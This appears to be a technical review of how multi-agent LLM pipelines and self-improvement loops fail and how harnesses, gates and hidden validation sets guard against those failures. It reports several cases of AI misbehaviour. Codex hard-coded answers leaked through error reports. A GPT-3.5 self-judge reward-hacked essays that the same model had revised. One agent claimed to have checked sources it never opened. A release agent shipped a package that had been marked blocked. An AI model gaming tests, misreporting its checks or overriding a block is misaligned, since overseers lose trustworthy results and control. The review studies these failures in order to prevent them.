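Heng tested this with GPT-6 Sol on 40 tasks. In each, the model read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. When it could see the last event, it answered all 40 correctly. When that event was hidden, three answers fitted the log equally well, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, which is not significantly better than chance. More reasoning effort, a second agent that checked the answer, and a majority vote over five answers made no significant difference. The model again got all 40 right when it had either a sentence stating the current version or a tool that could read the hidden event.

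In a companion study with 80 new tasks, random guessing would have got about 27 right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6. Haiku nearly always answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong in these tasks. That is a natural assumption in a pipeline when a handoff doesn't mention a change. These experiments confirm that models can't overcome the limit by reasoning. They don't measure how often real handoffs lose a deciding fact, because Heng built the tasks to meet the theorem's conditions.

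### Complete information that does not fit together

Information can look correct in each component but be inconsistent across the pipeline. In one of Heng's examples, a design agent records a beam as 1,000 millimeters long. A fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. A cost agent correctly converts 40 inches to 1.016 meters. Each record looks plausible next to the one before it, and the error shows only when someone compares the final 1.016 meters with the original 1 meter.

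Checking each pair of neighboring components is enough to catch conflicts if the links between components form a tree. A chain is a tree, and so is a team in which everyone reconciles only with an orchestrator that holds all the shared information. If the links form a loop, at least one check has to cover the whole loop. Heng had agents match terms between several databases of concepts, with each agent seeing only one pair of databases. The merged results contained conflicts in 9 of 40 tasks. Pairwise checks found none of them, while a check of the whole network found all nine. Repairing them made the matches slightly less accurate overall.

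A limit that applies to the whole team causes a similar problem. In another experiment, three agents shared a budget of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all five runs, with a median of 70 commands. Showing them the running total lowered the median to 29, but they still exceeded the budget in four of five runs. They stayed within it every time when the harness refused the 21st command, and also when it gave each role a fixed quota. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference is large. The harness should enforce a limit like this, because telling every agent about it isn't enough.

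The harness can also guard against outdated information by recording which version of each fact an agent has read and checking, just before a change takes effect, that the version is still current. In simulated customer-service tasks where a figure changed after an agent had read it, the agent acted on the old figure in all 10 runs with ordinary policy checks, but never with version checks.

### Contracts between stages

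A stage contract specifies what a stage must receive and deliver, in a form that software can check. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research pipeline with 23 stages, each with its own contract. Each contract lists the required input fields and their types, the expected output fields, the acceptance criteria and error codes.

The hypothesis stage, for instance, must deliver at least two hypotheses marked as falsifiable, and it is prompted to give a measurable prediction and a failure condition for each. Its error codes start with "E-HYPO". If a failed stage returns a code instead of a written explanation, ordinary program code can decide whether to rerun it, go back a stage or stop.

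An early version of AutoResearchClaw had 12 stages. One model call had to search the literature, screen the results and extract the useful knowledge, and its poor output harmed every later stage. Liu and colleagues also tried more than 30 stages, but then the system spent too much effort reconstructing the context for each one. The final version has 23 stages, including four for the literature work: planning the search, collecting papers, screening them and extracting knowledge. They chose 23 by trial and error and published no scores for the other versions, so the number may not suit another pipeline. In general, splitting a stage makes each job simpler and adds a place to check the work, but it also adds a handoff.

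Contracts guarantee only that a field is present, so a model can still mark a hypothesis as falsifiable when it isn't. Structured notes also helped little in Liu's hidden-rule games, where the writers had not yet worked out what belonged in the fields. Contracts are better suited to information that an earlier stage already has, such as constraints. The four fields for a blocking requirement are a reasonable minimum, and the harness should copy them unchanged from stage to stage. When Sun and colleagues passed the fields on directly, no requirement was lost.

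### How much a gate can achieve

A harness can enforce acceptance criteria as gates. These gates matter more in long pipelines because small error rates accumulate. If each of $n$ stages succeeds with probability $p$ and the result is right only if every stage succeeds, the pipeline succeeds with probability $p^n$. For ten stages with a 95% success rate each, that is about 60%.

Now add a gate after every stage that catches a share $c$ of the errors and allows one retry. A stage then succeeds with probability

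$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,c\,p$$

The gate's benefit depends mostly on the share of errors it catches. If it catches 80%, $p'$ is 0.988 and the ten-stage pipeline succeeds 89% of the time. If the checker shares the producer's blind spots and catches only 20%, $p'$ is 0.9595 and the pipeline succeeds 66% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, and that the gate never rejects good work. All three can fail. A model that misunderstood the task the first time may well do so again, and if only half of the retries succeed, the 0.89 falls to 0.74. If the gate also rejects a share $f$ of good work, and the pipeline accepts the second attempt without another check, the formula becomes

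$$p' = p + p(1 - p)(c - f)$$

With $c = 0.8$, rejecting 10% of good work lowers the pipeline's success rate from 0.89 to 0.84. A gate that rejects good and bad work at the same rate uses extra resources without improving the success rate.

A single gate at the end is less effective. If it catches 80% of bad results and reruns the whole pipeline once, the success rate is 0.79. It triggers a rerun about a third of the time, which adds 3.2 stage runs on average, compared with 0.4 for gates after every stage. However, it needs only one check instead of ten. More retries would raise the calculated success rates, but retrying until the gate accepts creates a feedback loop that selects for passing the gate.

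AutoResearchClaw has a gate against invented results. The system keeps a registry of every number its experiments produced, and the writing component can read this registry but not change it. If a number in a draft's abstract or results does not match the registry, the system rejects the draft. Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten topics with and without this gate. An evaluation accepted three papers with the gate and five without it, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

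The same gate let through a paper with no usable finding. Its experiment was supposed to compare eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy, but all eight gave the same result, zero bias. The numbers matched the registry because they were real measurements from the experiment, and the gate could not test whether the experiment answered the question. To find that kind of error, a checker would have to check whether the conditions differ at all.

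### What makes a checker independent

A checker is independent to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the producer. It may have different evidence, use a different model, or run a test whose outcome does not depend on a model's judgment. Using different evidence has the clearest measured benefit.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On questions that draw on several documents, giving the agents a retriever cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Given the theorem, we would expect this when the problem is a missing fact, because another agent with the same evidence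 can correct a mistake in reasoning but can't supply the fact.

The evidence for using a different model is more mixed. Single-model teams more often failed to recover from mistakes than teams that combined different models, which suggests that copies of a model share blind spots. But the teams that combined models had more communication failures.

Pitre and colleagues also built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of them and had problems reaching consensus in 83.4%. High figures are unsurprising for debates that ended with a wrong answer, so comparing them with successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, but agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

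Agreement between agents is therefore a poor test of whether work should pass to the next stage. When the initial majority was wrong, the debate corrected it only about a third of the time. Agents that started out right but in the minority lost the argument more than twice as often as they won it. Confidence is no better, since the agents became more confident even when they were wrong. The debates used open models weaker than the best current ones, so the exact rates may be out of date.

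Reading the same arguments can also mislead an outside judge. Pitre and colleagues asked a language model to predict, after each round, whether the agents were about to agree too early. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small statistical model scored 0.75 without the text, using only how the agents' answers and stated confidence changed from round to round.

Agents rarely look for independent evidence on their own. Shekkizhar and colleagues sorted the failures in their runs into 20 types, grouped under finding and delegating to other agents, keeping facts and records consistent, verification, and conduct. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" about passages another agent had quoted, without opening any of the pages. Such claims were checked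 only where the system's rules required it. Software did most of the tagging, so the researchers may have missed some exceptions, but checking was at least very rare.

When one stage correctly decides that work should stop, the pipeline also needs a way to enforce that decision. In one software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. A harness that prevents the release of blocked packages would have stopped this, whatever the release agent decided.

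Executable tests make a review less dependent on judgment, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. In one of Heng's coding tasks, teams with a dedicated verifier wrongly approved their work in all five ordinary runs. Heng then enforced the command budget and added a gate that required both a passing verdict and a successful rerun of the visible check. Teams still wrongly approved their work in two of five runs.

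## Feedback loops that revise work against a score

A pipeline can go on revising its work after the last gate and keep whichever version scores best. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized a minimal loop of this kind, called autoresearch, in March 2026. A coding agent changes the program that trains a small language model, runs it, scores the result, keeps the change if the score improved, and records what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

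Anyone who builds such a loop has to decide who does the scoring, how much noise and delay to accept in the score, what the agent remembers, and when it should stop or change direction.

### Choices within the loop

The rule for keeping changes limits what the agent can find. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) gave one agent ten weeks to design an image-recognition network. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, and always continued from the best version so far, a method called greedy hill-climbing. It can't return to an earlier branch or combine two changes that each fail alone, so it can get stuck like the chatbot whose query writer and retriever had to change together. Late in the project, the agent wrote several times that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small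 variation on the current one.

A loop can instead keep many versions and continue from any of them. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for machine-learning competitions. With eight GPUs and a shared pool of solutions, it outranked 76% of the human entrants on average after 72 hours. When the eight GPUs shared nothing and started from scratch each time, it outranked 65%, about the same as a single GPU with a pool (64%).

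A score that arrives quickly allows more experiments but may measure something slightly different from what the designer wants. Karpathy's improvements carried over from a small model to a larger one, but in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, several settings had opposite effects at different scales. Training on blended pairs of images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on a benchmark with 10 classes and raised it by 0.77 points on one with 100. The agent kept its old settings on the larger benchmark and rechecked them only when a person told it to. Recording the conditions under which each result held would show which results need rechecking.

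### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Karpathy's experiments took five minutes each. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes how Amazon's engineers used the loop to run more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of a book recommendation system. System A learns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related books close together. Each of its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. System B gives each book a short code that places it in a hierarchy of clusters, and its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An experiment on System A cost about 760 times as much as one on System B.

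The engineers identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | System A | System B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and timeouts | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst run | Repair code before it runs (A); undo failed changes (B) |
| Repeating ideas that had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents | Notes that carry over between runs |
| Small changes without progress | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments | A new direction from a critic agent (A) or a person (B) |
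| Costly experiments with little to gain | Not counted | 10 experiments | Same as for crashes |
| Optimizing a flawed metric | Did not arise | No run of 15 met all three criteria | More metrics and human checks, with partial success |

The remedies fall into three groups, "prevent", "persist" and "redirect". For prevention, System A had an agent that corrected each training script before it ran. On its first use, the agent fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for more than ten hours. System B could let its experiments fail and then undo the change, because they used few resources.

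Persistent notes helped less. System B's notes recorded that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed and included an instruction not to try it again, but the agent tried it at least six times. As with the shared command budget, the harness could have enforced the rule instead.

System A had a critic agent that suggested a new approach only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. The critic reacted to noise when the window was three experiments and reacted too late when it was eight. Its most useful suggestion was to stop adjusting the model and build better inputs from data on which books customers bought together. The main metric rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

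That metric, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to a previous one. The engineers' version, which took four weeks, scored 3.79%. The loop's best version scored 6.90% (1.82 times as much) on the best of 11 evaluation dates and averaged 6.18% (1.63 times as much) across all 11. On System B, the main metric rose from 0.348 to 0.735, a factor of 2.1. During an unrelated experiment on System A, the agent noticed that about 83% of the catalog had no purchase links and therefore no embedding. Without being asked, it gave these books embeddings based on their text.

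The study had no controlled ablation, so it can't establish how much each agent contributed. Recall@6 peaked at 4.17% with the research agent alone, 5.48% with the code-fixing agent added, and 6.90% with the critic as well. But each later configuration started from the discoveries of the previous one and came after more experiments. The gains were measured offline, and tests with customers were still under way when the paper appeared.

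### How a better metric gave worse clusters

System B's main metric, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books within each cluster are. It combines the average similarity at the top three levels of the hierarchy:

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

The agent raised coherence by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. More codes produce smaller clusters, and the books in a small cluster tend to be more alike. But at the deeper levels many clusters shrank to a single book, so the hierarchy was no longer useful for finding related books. The agent could read the evaluator's results but not change its code. This prevented tampering but not the shrinking clusters, because the metric itself rewarded them.

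The engineers limited the number of levels and added measures of genre purity and cluster size. None of the next 15 runs met all three targets, which were for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size. The engineers concluded that the conflict between the targets was structural, and a person designed a processing step outside the model to handle it. More than 150 failed attempts support that conclusion but don't prove it, since the agent could change only the settings and architecture. The paper calls this failure metric fixation because the agent never asked whether the metric was right or the targets were feasible.

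The same problem makes the 2.1-fold gain hard to interpret. Most of it came in the first phase, when the agent enlarged the codebook, among other changes. Some of the gain may therefore be the effect the engineers later tried to prevent.

### Why keeping the best score inflates it

Even with a well-chosen metric, a loop that keeps the best score favors lucky candidates, as in the earlier example of the 30 equally good prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, modeled it for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. Suppose each round produces $K$ candidates whose true effects vary with standard deviation $s$, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $e$. On average, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain by

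$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates.

For example, let a round produce four rewrites that on average make the system 5 points worse, with true effects that vary by 5 points. The table shows the average result for the rewrite that scores best:

| | 16 test questions | 256 test questions |
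|---|---|---|
| Typical measurement error | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Measured effect of the winner | +6.5 points | +0.8 points |
| True effect of the winner | −2.7 points | −0.4 points |

With 16 questions, the loop would usually keep a change that makes the system worse and record it as a clear improvement. The assumption that most rewrites do harm is realistic, because Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did.

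The formula assumes new test questions in every round, but most loops reuse the same ones. A candidate that won by luck then keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat it. This can block both harmful changes and real improvements. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though they could not separate it from other causes.

They also ran loops with Qwen models and checked the results on 600 unseen questions. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to a better system on a task of sorting questions by type, where the smaller model's true gain was 24.2 points with 256 questions and 13.7 with 16. On grade-school mathematics, the larger set made no clear difference. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions showed gains of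 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

#### Large and hidden validation sets

Overfitting can be mild when the validation set is large and the agent sees only its scores on that set. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models for eight tasks, from predicting incomes to generating images. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Scores on validation data and unseen data stayed close, even after hundreds of experiments on some tasks.

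The agents did as well or slightly better when the harness told them only whether a model had improved on the best so far. This one-bit feedback also permits a guarantee for accuracy scores. With a limit of 50 tries and seven improvements, an agent can receive only a limited number of feedback sequences, so its models can depend on the validation data in only a limited number of ways. With 95% probability, the validation accuracy after every improvement $j$ is within

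$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy. Here $n$ is the number of validation examples, $N_j$ is the number of feedback sequences that can lead to the $j$th improvement, and $\delta_j$ is that improvement's share of the 5% risk of error. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences. With 5,000 examples the margin is 4.7 points, but with 16 it would be 83 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The size of the validation sets probably explains much of the difference from Hu and Tang's results.

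The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples.

A score can also be unreliable because the agent computes it. Earlier competition agents got worse results during long searches, which researchers blamed on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline by letting agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores. The system's average percentile fell from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. With fixed splits, hidden labels and a separate evaluator, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

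They then compared choosing the final solution on data used during the search with choosing it on data the search had never used. The difference was small, so the earlier decline came mostly from lucky splits and faulty evaluation code. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also tried hidden validation, along with stricter written guidelines, but had too little data to establish whether either helped.

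### Tests and answer keys

Automatic tests and metrics are fast and consistent, but an agent may learn the answers instead of solving the problem. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the task of identifying Quran verses in noisy transcripts of recitations, with three runs each and the same instructions. The agents could not edit the scoring program, but it scored them on the transcripts they were working with, and its error reports included the correct verses.

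Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude Code's. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely memorized answers, while Claude Code's contained none. After 13 experiments, when Claude Code had stopped, their average errors were much closer. Codex gained most of its lead later by adding special cases for the remaining errors.

The researchers then set aside test transcripts, removed the correct answers from the error reports, told both agents about the hidden test, and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared. On the hidden transcripts, Codex was better at finding and separating verses, with an error of 0.085 compared with 0.121 for the other agent, although one of its programs mistook ordinary speech for a recitation. Codex had produced both the most memorization and the better general method, and the two could not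 be told apart from the original score. The researchers made all four changes together and ran each agent three times, so the results don't show which change mattered most.

### Judges and self-criticism

Many results, such as essays and research papers, have no automatic test, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that such a judge can be unreliable when work is repeatedly revised against its scores. In the study, GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each and also judged them. People with a background in the humanities rated the essays by the same criteria. The model gave the revised essays much higher scores than the people did, and in the last round the human ratings fell while the model's scores stayed high. Both sets of scores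 improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation.

A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model's weakness as a judge does not fully explain the gap. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Sharing a history apparently led both to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and both models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. Giving the judge a fresh context takes little effort in any case.

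Newer models have not removed the problem. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of prompt optimization for legal review and code assessment. In one prototype, a model acting as a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected that version as the best.

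Self-criticism gives a model another chance to use the information it already has but adds no outside evidence. *RefineBench* (2025) tested whether models could improve their answers to open-ended questions over several turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. With specific feedback, strong models produced nearly perfect answers within five turns. These models were poor at finding faults in their own answers but could fix them once someone pointed them out. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, in which revision worked better when the model was told where an error was and what was wrong.

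Running code provides this kind of evidence. In one of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' tests, agents that could run code, read the error messages and try again ranked 5.5 percentile points higher after three hours than agents that wrote each solution in a single step. After 72 hours the gap had narrowed to 2.3 points, because the outer loop also passed error messages from one attempt to the next.

People can judge what no test covers, and they can change the goal, as Amazon's engineers did. But they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. In Wahi's system, an incorrect reference label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules so that its output would match the label. In the Quran study, both coding agents independently flagged one label as a probable error, and the researchers confirmed the error. A pipeline can save people time by sending them the cases where an agent and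 the reference answer disagree, instead of having them rate every version.

### What the remedies cost

An evaluator that the agent cannot edit is the easiest protection to add, but it works only if some data is hidden from the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of their labeled data, which the agents therefore could not train on. The harness also has to block less obvious routes to the answers. In the Quran study, one agent read another's unfinished solution through shared version-control files, and the researchers discarded the run. Each later run started in a fresh copy of the project without the version history. Wahi adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

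Wahi also rejects any change that fails a mechanical check, even if the model judge approves it. These checks can catch missing ratings or broken formatting, but the system still uses the judge because they can't determine whether a new rule is sensible.

A second metric can reveal damage that an average hides. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. Two candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. But the first lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086, and the second by only 0.004. A separate process compared the regional results and chose the second. The study has one clear case of this, and the check worked because somebody knew which regions mattered. If the loop also starts selecting on the second metric, that metric becomes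 another target and needs its own independent check.

Testing on fresh data corrects the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest version on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and took 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions had already used. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. Another check, based on work by Bertran and colleagues, is to have a new agent try to reproduce the result from a short description without seeing the validation data. In their tests, this caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It requires at least one more training run.

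Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help in Hu and Tang's full runs. Requiring statistical significance with 16 questions rejected good changes along with bad ones, which lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on question sorting.

Limiting the number of tries saves computation and reduces the opportunities for overfitting, and it often sacrifices little improvement because large gains tend to come early. One early change produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on Safdar and Saadeldin's first benchmark. But the best version of Amazon's System A came late in the project, and in the Quran study the agent that ran more experiments also found the better general method. A fixed limit would have prevented some of the memorization, but it could also have stopped useful work. A developer with hidden test data can instead end the search when the score on that data stops rising, although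 each check makes the score a slightly less reliable measure of performance on new examples.

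## One agent or several, and who coordinates them

Any of these loops can run with one agent or several, but adding agents doesn't guarantee a better result. Besides the number of agents, a designer has to choose how to arrange them, which determines what each agent sees, who decides what happens next, and who can catch a mistake.

### Five arrangements

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Each team had three working agents, and the centralized and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator.

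| Arrangement | What an agent sees | Who decides | Where someone can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | The whole task and all the work so far | The agent | In the agent's own later steps |
| Independent | The task and its own work | Each agent alone; an aggregator joins the answers | Nowhere, once an agent has finished |
| Centralized | Its own assignment; only the orchestrator sees every report | The orchestrator | When the orchestrator checks the reports |
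| Decentralized | Its own work and the other agents' messages | The agents together, after three rounds of debate | When agents challenge each other |
| Hybrid | Its assignment and some messages from other workers | The orchestrator | At the orchestrator and between workers |

The aggregator in the independent team doesn't compare the answers or take a vote, so that team's results are weak evidence about systems that sample several answers and pick the most common one.

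### Where teams helped and where they did harm

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. They kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model generates while thinking), so that a team could not score higher just by thinking more. The table shows average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent in brackets.

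| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
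| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Averaged over all the teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%.

Judging from the logs, the first and last rows seem to differ so much because a financial question can be split into parallel searches, while each step of a Minecraft task depends on the one before. A financial question may need news, regulatory filings and operating figures, which three agents can look for at the same time. The single agent searched one source after another and didn't cover enough of them. In the Minecraft benchmark, an agent might make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into a grid and crafting the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting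 to a third. But the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that extra agents stopped paying once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This figure comes from a regression, a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. In the regression, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

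$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, or a score of about 45%. Above that, a larger team lowers the predicted result.

The general trend is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors for a team to fix while coordination overhead stays the same. The exact threshold is much less certain. The 0.040 is not statistically significant (p = 0.487), so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The −0.236 is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after a correction for testing 19 terms at once (p = 0.084) or in an analysis that allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

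The single agent's score by itself is the only term that passes both stricter tests. It reflects only that systems do better where a single agent also does well. Kim and colleagues treat this result as confirmation of the threshold, but it would hold even if teams helped equally at every level.

In a further check on the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold gave the right answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The published scores reproduce that count if you compare the single agent with the best of the four teams. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so the best of the four team scores is probably inflated by luck. If you use the average team score instead, the threshold is right in 13 of the 16 cases. Similarly, if the single agent does badly by chance on its 20 tasks, its score falls below the threshold and the teams look better by comparison.

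The threshold is best used as a rule of thumb. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, calls it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Older figures from the study still circulate. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu), describes 180 configurations, the number before the researchers added the software and command-line benchmarks.

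### What the regression leaves unexplained

The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The 16 additional terms in the full version therefore raise R² by only 0.013.

Twelve of the 19 terms are not statistically significant. Seven of these involve a single quantity: team size, extra turns, message density, duplicated work, efficiency, error amplification and the square of model ability. The other five are interactions, in which one quantity changes the effect of another. Three combine the number of tools with extra turns, error amplification or model ability, and two combine model ability with efficiency or message density. The study had little chance of separating these effects, because it gave each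 arrangement a single value for each coordination measure and used that value for every benchmark.

The regression is better at ranking arrangements, and it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on three newer models on the web-browsing benchmark, it ranked the hybrid team first for all three, and in each case a centralized or decentralized team did better.

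The study puts error amplification at 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not ratios of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. The lower amplification figure for centralized teams fits the idea that an orchestrator stops errors from spreading, but the regression found no significant separate effect of error amplification on success.

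### What a team gains and what it pays

A team of agents can search several places at once, and each agent's context is free of the others' material. But the agents have to send each other messages, they may duplicate work, and no worker has all the information.

Suppose a question requires reading 12 company filings of 10,000 tokens each. A single agent reads 120,000 tokens. An orchestrator could instead give each of three agents four filings and a 2,000-token brief, and get back a 3,000-token report from each. These messages total 15,000 tokens, and each is written once and read once, which adds 30,000 tokens. The team uses 150,000 tokens, a quarter more than the single agent, but reads the filings in a third of the time.

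If the briefs are vague and each agent also reads two filings assigned to other agents, the total rises to 210,000 tokens, or 75% more than the single agent used. In this example, duplicated work uses twice as many tokens as the messages. Dividing the filings can also make contradictions harder to notice, which the token count doesn't measure. If the third filing contradicts the ninth, a single agent may notice, but the team can notice only if both reports mention the relevant figures.

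When the total token budget is fixed, coordination also leaves fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With 4,800 reasoning tokens each, the single agent had about 670 per turn, the centralized team 170 and the hybrid team 110.

### Equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent had the same limit on thinking tokens as each team in total. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

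| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Agents that work in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Agents with parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Agents with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Separate answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the smallest budget because it leaves no room for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was clearly ahead, but at 10,000 tokens three of the teams had almost caught up. The sequential team, which is the closest comparison because it also follows one chain of reasoning, stayed about four points behind. The single agent did not lead in every test. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions and the single agent scored 41.9%, though a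 prompt that asked the single agent for a longer analysis raised its score to 45.5%.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has $C$ could always write the same messages and answer from them, so the best possible answer based on $C$ is at least as good as the best one based on $M$.

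The inequality assumes a perfect reader of $C$, but real models often overlook or misread part of a long context. It also assumes that the team has no information the single agent lacks, which may be false if each agent searches the web and finds new documents.

To test the effect of poor context use, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3-30B's input. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Replacing tokens with a blank symbol gave a similar pattern. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept at least a small lead even at the highest damage level. The exception therefore seems to apply to badly corrupted input, where working in separate steps may help filter out the noise, and not to every long or cluttered context.

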